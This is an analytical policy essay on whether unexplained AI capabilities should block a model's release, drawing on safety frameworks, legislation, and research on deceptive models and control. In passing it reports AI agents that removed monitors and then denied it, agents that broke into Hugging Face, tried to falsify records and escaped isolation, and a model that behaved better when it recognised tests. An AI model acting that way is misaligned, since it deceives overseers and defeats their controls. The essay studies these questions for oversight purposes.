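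Being "on the trendline" is less reassuring if the line includes Mythos Preview, because including it makes the line steeper and the same score look more ordinary. NASA's standard for O-ring erosion drifted similarly. Anthropic could avoid this drift by continuing to publish each model's distance from the line it fitted before Mythos Preview. The recent fall in its models' losses is another reason not to assume the faster progress was temporary.

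### Restricted for what it could do

Mythos Preview was surprising, but Anthropic restricted it because of its measured ability to hack, not because of the surprise. The company gave access only to partners that Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes as a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. These partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

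The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and often turn them into working attacks, with little human help. In one outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. But it failed a similar test that simulated industrial equipment, and it couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured and fully updated isolation system. Anthropic concluded from these results that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own.

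Anthropic's stated reasons for the restriction did not depend on whether it had trained the model to hack or on how the model hacked. The model would have been just as useful to a criminal even if Anthropic had been able to describe every circuit involved.

The restriction didn't come from the Responsible Scaling Policy either, according to a footnote in the system card. The policy had no threshold for hacking. thezvi noted after Opus 4.7 came out that Anthropic still hadn't added one, and version 3.4's table of thresholds doesn't include one. Anthropic therefore made its most important release decision of that spring at its own discretion. It could spot a danger that was missing from its list, but another company in the same position could have released the model without breaking any rule of this kind.

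Results during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, the company set aside 24 hours to check a model's alignment before giving staff general access. The model's apparent capability prompted this very short check, but Anthropic did not have to explain why the model was so capable before letting staff use it.

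Anthropic later found a way to offer very capable models to the public without explaining them, by releasing one new model in two versions. According to Anthropic, the general version, Fable 5, has safeguards that block work in dangerous fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

Such blocks greatly reduced Opus 4.8's success in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic asked the model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software from a general description of each. It succeeded on the first try 78.8% of the time without safeguards and 1.0% of the time with them. Another test asked it to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into attacks. It fully succeeded in 8.8% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them, while Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 70.8% without safeguards. A developer might therefore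 prefer blocking a skill to explaining it, though these figures don't show how well the safeguards resist people trying hard to get round them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also begins with a list of dangers. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches the High level in one of these, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. As with Astra's hacking ability, the level depends on what the model can do, whether or not anyone predicted it.

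The same document lists minor updates with unexpectedly large capability gains, alongside new leading models, among the releases that may need the full set of tests. This rule is useful because a company might otherwise skip expensive tests on an update it expected to change very little. But "unexpectedly" is hard to apply without a written forecast, and the rule covers only capabilities. It would not have caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because sycophancy is a propensity. OpenAI's later promise to block launches on qualitative signals comes closer to covering such a case, though it leaves the company to judge which signals are serious enough.

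The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The company sets the alert thresholds of its early-warning evaluations below those levels so that it has time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous.

Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, and the company sets its alert at 60. If models gain 10 points between rounds of testing, the alert gives the company two rounds' warning. If a model unexpectedly gains 30 points, it can go from 55 to 85, passing the critical level before the alert goes off. The framework responds to danger, but its margin of safety depends on how well the company forecasts progress.

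### From computing power to unexpected behaviour

Early rules for testing models relied heavily on the amount of computing power used in training. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic's 2024 policy required comprehensive tests whenever effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.

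The first version of Anthropic's policy also required a buffer, meaning that tests were supposed to show a model would remain below a dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Meeting this rule required a forecast, although the rule appeared to be only about size. In October 2024 the company disclosed that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer. It explained that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

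Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much it will use. But the amount can't reveal a surprise, since two companies can use the same computing power and get very different models if one has better data or methods. Anthropic's current policy replaces the computing triggers with reports every three to six months and extra analysis of significantly more capable models.

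Lawmakers still use size to decide which models to regulate. According to GovAI, company frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. It is therefore unsurprising that these laws mostly respond to danger once a model is large enough for them to apply.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when they deploy it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

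One kind of incident in SB 53 resembles a departure in engineering. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Astra agent that removed a monitor in October and then denied it might qualify, though OpenAI could argue that a false statement during a routine programming task doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe, or that the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Even if it did qualify, the law would require OpenAI to report the incident but not to explain why it happened, and the model could stay on sale.

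New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU comes closest to asking developers to look for surprises. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties. Signatories agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, partly to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. A fixed list of tests can miss these because it covers only what someone thought to test for.

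The code also asks developers to define tiers of risk, at least some of them based on capabilities, and to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

The code therefore contains a written forecast and a search for results that nobody forecast, both of which a rule about surprises would need. But a mismatch between forecast and results doesn't itself trigger testing or restrictions. A developer that expected to reach a tier in 2028 but reached it in 2027 would have to assess the danger and put the right safeguards in place, just as it would have a year later. It could then release the model without finding out why its forecast was wrong.

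## Why might an unexplained capability be a reason to withhold a model?

An unexplained capability can be a reason to withhold a model because tests alone may not show that the model is safe. A developer that can't explain a test result may not know how far the result extends or what else the tests missed. A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Companies also have less reason to study their models if they can sell them without understanding them. These arguments mostly justify more testing, monitoring and limits on use, and few people who make them want to ban every model with an unexplained capability.

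### From the test to the world

A company can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations in which customers will use it. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the company can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but attackers don't choose their tasks from a test set.

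To extend a test result to untested tasks, the company needs a reason to think that the model will handle them in the same way. An explanation of how the model works could provide one if it showed that the model had learned a general method rather than a shortcut. Without an explanation, the company doesn't know what the model will do outside the tests, so on this argument it shouldn't release the model to people who will use it for untested tasks.

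Test results have both understated and overstated what AI systems can do. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that when other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Go programs, by contrast, were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, but Russell (2023) reports in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that his research group showed an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play.

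If the developers of the Go programs had known how the programs evaluated a position, they might have found the weakness themselves. It is less clear that an explanation would have helped with GPT-4 Turbo, because the improvement came from software outside the model.

Medicines are the best counterexample to this argument, since regulators approve some drugs even though nobody knows how they work. Doctors mostly prescribe those drugs for the illnesses studied in the trials, while a general-purpose model has no such limit. But a company could set one instead of withholding the model, by selling it only for uses the company has tested thoroughly.

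The argument also applies to writing essays as much as to hacking, so it can justify withholding a model only if a failure in situations the tests didn't cover would do serious harm.

A company may not need to explain a capability to assess the risk of deliberate misuse. Barnett and Thiergart note that this risk depends on what people can get the model to do, so the company could rely on testers who are better at this than any attacker. Its testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time missed important threats, and testers lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. The case for requiring an explanation is therefore stronger for a model that anyone can download.

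### Thirty surprises seen once

If a developer's forecasts and tests missed one capability, they may also have missed others, including dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) call this the "unexpected capabilities problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They point out that nobody can test a model on every task it might be good at, and that users keep finding things its developers missed. For example, users discovered that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. Years after GPT-3's release, another user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

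Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing developed one method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs to see whether any cause a fault.

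Suppose testers record 200 surprising results from a model and sort them into kinds. Thirty kinds appear only once, and the other 170 results belong to kinds that appear at least twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n* = 30 / 200 = 15%

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of results. To see why this works, pick any of the 200 results and imagine that it came last. It would have been new if no other result was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200.

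At that rate, the testers would need about seven more surprises, on average, to find a new kind. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n* for *n* results, so with 200 results the typical error is below about seven percentage points. The company has to record repeats too. If it logs each kind only the first time someone sees it, every kind will appear once and the estimate will always be 100%.

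The formula assumes that each result is a random draw and that the chance of drawing each kind stays about the same. But testers search only some of the places where surprises might be. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If all the testers write in English, the 15% doesn't cover surprises that appear only in Finnish.

Testers also choose what to try next based on what they have found, which can bias the estimate. If they reproduce each of the 30 one-off surprises once, they have 230 results and no kind that appears only once, so the estimate falls to zero even though they haven't looked anywhere new. If they avoid everything they have already seen, the estimate will be too high. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem "adaptive bias" and proposes estimators that allow for it in automated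 software testing. Findings may also depend on one another. In a language model, for example, one new skill might produce ten apparently different surprises. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses such dependence for software.

A company could reduce these problems by asking some of its testers to try a random sample of real users' requests. Even then, the 15% would be the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind, whether dangerous or harmless. If one in 50 new kinds were dangerous, the next surprise would have a 0.3% chance of being both new and dangerous. This is small for a single surprise, but a popular model may produce thousands.

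A company can test directly for dangers that people have already thought of, such as hacking, and a model's surprising ability to add is very weak evidence about those. But the company wouldn't know to test for a danger that nobody had thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that no human expert had considered.

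The objection that companies find many surprises only by releasing their models is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. If so, withholding a model could delay the discoveries that would make it safer. A company can get some of the benefit by releasing the model to a small group first and keeping the ability to withdraw it, which it would lose by publishing the model's parameters.

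In this argument, a capability is unexplained if the company's forecasts did not predict it. If the company later learns exactly how its model adds numbers, it still has little reason to trust the forecasts that missed this skill. It would do better to look for other skills they might have missed. The argument therefore gives more support to starting open-ended testing when an unexpected capability appears than to withholding the model until the company can explain the skill it already found.

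### When the model can recognise a test

Developers judge a model's tendencies mainly by watching what it does. If a model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, and can tell when it is being tested, it could behave well until the test is over. Its test results would look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. To tell the two apart, developers need to know why the model behaves as it does.

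Part of this has already happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. This shows that a perfect score can depend on the model recognising the test, though not that the model had a hidden goal.

Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, proposed testing the developers as well as the model. Developers would have to show that they understood "what sort of model they got and why they got it", and to show more understanding the more capable the model proved in ordinary tests. Hubinger thought that catching a highly capable model in a deception might be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. He worried that if a model counted as safe once it passed behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to work on that kind of training.

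Hubinger wanted a test of understanding that did not require any particular research method, so an explanation based on how a model was trained could count as well as one based on its internal mechanisms. He wanted the test to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and ideally to become stricter as models become more capable. He later added that it should cover the worst cases, since a developer might understand a model's average behaviour on a narrow set of tasks and still miss a rare disaster.

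He admitted that nobody had such a test, and that there might not even be an example of a model that someone understood well enough to pass one. He considered several candidates:

- **Causal scrubbing** is too easy to pass, since it would accept an empty explanation.
- **Auditing games** ask investigators to find differences between models, such as a flaw that someone has planted. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes one that Anthropic ran, in which several teams found the flaw, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Hubinger's objection is that these games test the investigators' tools, not how well a developer understands a particular model.
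- **Predicting a model's behaviour** in new situations sounds better, but a developer could train a similar model, see what it does and copy the answers.
- **Removing a behaviour** by deleting training data, without adding any, would show that the developer knew where the behaviour came from. Hubinger thought this too expensive to do literally.

A regulator could make copying harder by asking for predictions of what changing a particular part of the model will do, as researchers did for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. But Hubinger's deeper worry would remain, because predicting a model's ordinary behaviour successfully may not mean predicting what it will do in the rare situation where it could cause serious damage, and nobody can safely test that situation.

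He also suggested a milder version that could work if AI improves slowly enough, in which companies would have to explain each failure after it happened. A company that could explain all of its failures would have shown considerable understanding. OpenAI would not have met this standard in October 2026, when it had no satisfying explanation for agents that disabled their monitoring. The milder version also depends on the failures being small enough to recover from.

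### Skills and intentions

Hubinger's proposal is about alignment, not capabilities. He thought developers could measure capabilities well enough by testing behaviour if they first fine-tuned the model on the task, and he explained why a few months later.

Suppose a model can add but gets sums wrong on purpose, and its developer trains it on worked examples. The training corrects every wrong answer, so to keep hiding the skill, the model would have to interfere with its own training. Hubinger called this "gradient hacking" and expected it to be difficult until models were well beyond human ability. But a model that behaves well only under observation already gives the answers the training rewards, so the training doesn't correct it.

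This method works only if people can supply good examples. If they can't, developers can use reinforcement learning instead. But a model could avoid ever attempting the task properly, leaving no success to reward. Hubinger called this "exploration hacking".

By 2026 his division between capabilities and alignment had become harder to defend on the capabilities side. Barnett and Thiergart had already objected that developers can't train a model on examples that don't exist, such as security flaws of a type no human has found. With GPT-6 Astra, this objection now matters for one of the most dangerous capabilities. Developers can still use behavioural tests to prove that a model has a skill, but it is harder to use them to rule out a greater one.

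The alignment side looks stronger than it did in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their actions, and another OpenAI agent removed a monitor and then denied it. But neither incident involved a model deliberately scoring badly on a test of what it could do, so Hubinger's division is still useful for most skills that people can demonstrate themselves.

Under his proposal, a company wouldn't have to explain a model's surprising ability to add numbers. But if the model also turned out to be much more capable overall than expected, the company would have to understand more about how it tends to behave before releasing it.

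The best objection is that good safeguards can make up for a lack of understanding. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, study models that might scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They break the risk down as follows:

*P*(harm) = *P*(can scheme) × *P*(will scheme, if it can) × *P*(harm, if it schemes)

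They thought the science behind the middle term, the chance that a model able to scheme would do so, was too immature for developers to rely on. A developer could instead argue that the model isn't able to scheme, or that it couldn't do serious harm if it tried. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is certainly able to scheme, has a 10% chance of doing so, and would then have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The risk of disaster is 2%. If better safeguards cut the last figure to 1%, the risk falls to 0.1% without anyone learning more about the model's intentions.

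This is a good answer if the safeguards work. But Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that many of the assumptions behind such arguments had not yet been confidently met, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation meant to contain them. A developer with weak containment has a much greater need to understand its model.

### Who has to prove it?

In industries such as nuclear power, the company has to show that the risk is acceptably low. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) argues that developers of highly capable AI should have to do the same, and that a poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk. On this view, a developer can't treat a model as safe just because nobody has found evidence that it is dangerous.

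Their proposal asks regulators to set a limit for each type of risk, for example 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers would have to show that they were below these limits, using evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training.

The paper suggests a demanding test of a developer's tools for examining models' internal workings. A regulator might give the developer 100 models that answer a set of questions identically. An unknown number of the models would have been trained to disobey when nobody is paying attention, and the developer would have to identify them using only those tools. Passing would show that the tools can detect this kind of deception, at least when someone has planted it.

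The numerical limits are harder to apply. Even if a company could safely test for a disaster repeatedly, it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. The trials would also have to resemble real use. For rare catastrophes, a regulator would have to rely heavily on judgement, whichever side had to prove its case.

The burden of proof also affects what companies choose to study. If a company can release a model without understanding it, a competitor may get ahead while it spends time on understanding. If companies had to show understanding before release, they would need to do that research to make money. Hubinger hoped such a requirement would lead companies to put a huge amount of effort into understanding their models, and Russell expected safety rules to push developers to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable.

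Developers may not be able to meet the requirement for a long time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them "could easily take decades". It also recommends introducing risk management measures early and improving them with experience. Russell responds to this kind of difficulty by arguing that providers should have to show that their systems meet the safety criteria, and adds, "If that's not possible, so be it." His reply is persuasive if the likely alternative is a catastrophe, but much less so for a model whose only unexplained skill is arithmetic.

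### From disclosure to prohibition

Amodei thinks developers urgently need to understand their models, but in his April 2025 essay he asked for only the mildest rules. He wrote that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how it worked. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, which might be too late.

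Yet Amodei opposed requiring companies to examine their models in this way at that stage, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wanted the law to make them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, so that democratic countries could spend part of their lead on understanding AI before building the most powerful systems. Amodei runs a company that a stricter law would bind, so his view calls for some caution. But Hubinger, who wanted a standard based on understanding, had also struggled to decide what it should test.

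Anderljung and colleagues would go further but still allow many poorly understood models. If a risk assessment found no severe danger but left considerable uncertainty, they suggest monitoring the model carefully and limiting who can receive its parameters. The developer could lift these restrictions after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk. They would bar deployment only if a model posed a severe risk that safeguards couldn't reduce with enough confidence.

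Russell told the Senate that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, and he did not ask for a ban on everything unexplained. He proposed that regulators remove a system from the market if it does something clearly unacceptable, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. The attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify, but the model mainly responsible was never on the market, so regulators could not have removed it.

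Wasil and colleagues would withhold a model if its developer couldn't show that the risks were below the limits. The developer might be able to do this without explaining every capability, since Wasil and colleagues also describe kinds of evidence other than the model's internal workings.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, come closest to making explanation a condition of development. They would prohibit AI development above a computing-power limit unless developers could show that their systems were "safe, well-understood, and controllable". They concede that experts don't know how to show this, so at first the rule would probably stop all development above the limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similarly strict standard for one central project to build very advanced AI. The project's technical teams would have to make a convincing safety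 case to its board before passing each of a series of thresholds, although, according to the paper, full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible.

Under both of these strict proposals, a model above the limit would need the same proof of safety even if it did exactly what its developer had predicted.

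## What is wrong with making explanation a condition of release?

Requiring an explanation before release would probably block every leading model, or none of them once regulators began granting exceptions. It could also block tools that have proved reliable in trials, and divert investigators from known dangers to harmless surprises. Developers would have a reason to invent explanations, and a company that held back alone might lose customers to one that didn't. Most of these problems arise because release depends on finding an explanation, and they would be much smaller if developers only had to look for one.

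### Nobody passes, or everybody does

No leading model could be released if developers first had to explain the mechanism behind everything it can do. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

A regulator could then either stop all new releases or grant waivers. If every model needs a waiver, signing them soon becomes routine, as it did with the shuttle's O-rings. If the regulator stopped all new releases, customers would keep using the models already on sale, which nobody can explain either, even if a newer one behaved better.

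Some people, including Stuart Russell, would accept a halt if developers couldn't show that their models were safe. That position is consistent for someone who thinks the next models could cause a catastrophe, but a ban or a limit on computing power would be a more honest way to impose a halt than a requirement that nobody can meet.

The rule could instead require explanations only for listed dangers, such as hacking. It would no longer block a model for unexpectedly being able to add, but it would still block every model that is good at hacking. If the regulator accepted a loose explanation, such as that the model learned to hack in training, all of these models would pass again.

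Requiring an explanation only for particular uses is more practical, and some customers already do this. Amodei writes that companies don't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully set the limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. A railway can refuse to let an unexplained model control its signals while others still use it to write letters.

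### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring AI systems to be explainable, pointing out that doctors prescribe medicines such as lithium without knowing how they work. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, London wrote, because they know almost all the causes involved. Medical knowledge is much patchier, and medical explanations have often been wrong.

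A plausible explanation for a treatment can be wrong, and it can take trials to show this. For years surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, and had a plausible explanation for why they would. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of those people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

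London concluded that the accuracy of medical AI should have to be proven against existing care, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models was "simply a lethal prejudice". If an unexplained system finds 95 of 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 85, choosing the explainable one means missing ten more tumours.

The usual counterexample is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the score to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers preferred a less accurate system that they could read and correct. London replied that the network was right about who died under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. This is a fair answer,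 but someone first has to trace the odd result to the way hospitals treat asthma, so London's own solution needs an explanation by training.

Other writers on medicine are less willing to give up explanations. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors will use it and interpret its results properly, which may be a good reason to prefer one they can understand. Blackman reviewed the debate and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

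### Is there a controlled trial for a general-purpose model?

Researchers can run controlled trials of AI, but each trial answers a narrow question. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o measured whether users liked the new version, not whether it flattered them. METR's trial with programmers measured their speed on one kind of work, and newer models made its result out of date within months.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

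Drug companies have an easier task than AI developers because they can usually assume that no patient is trying to turn the drug into a weapon. A drug also can't detect that it is in a trial and behave differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's alignment tests.

Even for a single medical task, good results in the developer's own tests may not carry over to real use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool that did well when its developer, the medical software company Epic, tested it, but failed in hospitals.

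Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has been reliable in less critical work, somewhat as a drug moves through the phases of a trial. This is a sensible way for a hospital or a bank to introduce AI. But a company that releases a general-purpose model to the public can't make users start with less critical work, and some will try it on something important on the first day.

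London also wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it had proved accurate, and to discourage other uses. That limit would suit a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, which researchers can compare with radiologists on 10,000 scans, but it would stop companies from selling ChatGPT or Claude for general use, as they do now. A developer can therefore use London's argument to avoid explaining a model only if it accepts a limit that few developers of general-purpose models would want.

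### Seventeen million lines of proof

When people can check an output completely, it doesn't matter how a model produced it. The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge provided no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

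The next day, Lean's users certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in the library. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. They ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

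Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second program separately checked almost 1.5 million declarations, the definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and found no errors. Explanations are taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers was still a draft on 22 November and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they understand why, and without knowing how Claude found the proof. A rule that made them wait for either explanation would not have made the result more certain.

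Very few uses of AI have such an exact standard of success, and it is hard to write one even in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

and states that it has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean using its "natural numbers" and get a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0 + 0 = 0. A person has to notice the mistake. Buzzard also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October, and that in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

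Nobody can formally specify what makes medical advice good or a meeting summary fair. Programmers can test software, but a test covers only what someone thought to include. After an OpenAI agent removed a monitor from a program in October, the program might still have passed every test of its main job. A proof is harmless while people check it, but an agent that sends emails or logs in to other computers may do damage before anyone looks.

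Companies release models rather than individual outputs. The checks on Alpöge's proof showed that the proof was correct, but they are no evidence that the model behind it would behave well with an internet connection. A rule could reasonably exempt a service that delivers only proofs that have passed Lean's checks, but not a general-purpose model just because some of its outputs can be checked.

### Harmless surprises and expected dangers

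In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis had led Claude to a different new result, an "unintended byproduct." Two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and a Lean version passed the standard check. The result couldn't hurt anyone. But a model trained to break into computers would be very dangerous even if its developer had forecast its success rate exactly and nothing it did surprised them.

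Requiring a developer to explain every surprising skill before release could therefore waste a lot of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has 20 unexpected skills, one of them dangerous, and four dangerous skills that its developer had forecast. Explaining a skill takes five days. Under this rule, the developer would spend 100 days explaining the surprises, 95 of them on harmless skills, and none on the four dangers it had forecast. If it instead spent half a day checking whether each surprise was dangerous, and five days explaining each of the five dangerous skills, it would need only 35 days.

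*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) goes further and argues that nobody can judge most risks of misuse by studying a model alone. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked page, which is not shown to the model. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. A perfect explanation of how the model writes persuasively would not help, because the same circuits would produce an honest advertisement.

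They would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and lists of dangerous websites. For biological weapons, their later essay recommends screening materials and controlling their purchase. They make a few exceptions, including for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of these criticisms compelling, and reports the related complaint that restricting models can block useful applications while preventing little harm.

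*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards make most sense in the model and others in the systems around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI's agents broke in without any criminal asking them to, and their propensity to do so was part of the problem, along with the weak isolation around them. The 2024 article was mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their argument applied less strongly to accidents. In their 2025 essay they still put the main defence against misaligned AI outside the model. They expected badly behaved systems to fail early tests before getting access to anything important, but OpenAI's agents got out during a test.

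Explaining a model's skills might not reveal whether it is deceptive. Today's tools for looking inside models make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything, and researchers who find no deceptive mechanism can't easily tell whether they have missed one. Many researchers have reasoned that developers should rely on looking inside because a deceptive model's internal workings are much harder to fake than its behaviour. Nanda, who once agreed, now thinks that neither looking inside nor studying behaviour will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people.

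Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods. Developers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model concludes it isn't being tested, ask many copies of the model the same question and look for inconsistencies, or have a second model read the first one's reasoning. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive models and interpretability catches 60%. If their failures are unrelated, only 8% of deceptive models would get past both (0.2 × 0.4), while 40% would get past interpretability alone. In practice, some models would probably be hard for both methods to catch, so the combination would miss more than 8%.

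Under this argument, developers can still look for an explanation, but they shouldn't treat it as a certificate of safety. Nanda still wants companies to invest in interpretability, and is unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to know about new capabilities early. They would use adversarial testing to learn what attackers can now do, so that others can prepare. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". A developer that investigates surprises quickly would help them react.

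### Convenient explanations and impatient rivals

If a release worth billions of dollars depends on an explanation, the developer will find one, perhaps without lying. In a paper on medical AI summarised by HealthExec, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues describe the common technique of fitting a simple, readable formula to the outputs of a black box. The black box still makes the decisions, and the formula only approximates them. A formula that agrees with a model 98% of the time would look convincing in a report to a regulator, but the dangerous cases could all be in the remaining 2%.

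A developer could also avoid surprises by not looking for them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a company tests hard enough to discover that criminals could use its model for hacking, and can't prevent it, the company has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so it is better off not finding out. They therefore want outsiders to lead such tests. Outside testing would also make it harder to get away with false explanations, though someone would still have to judge borderline cases.

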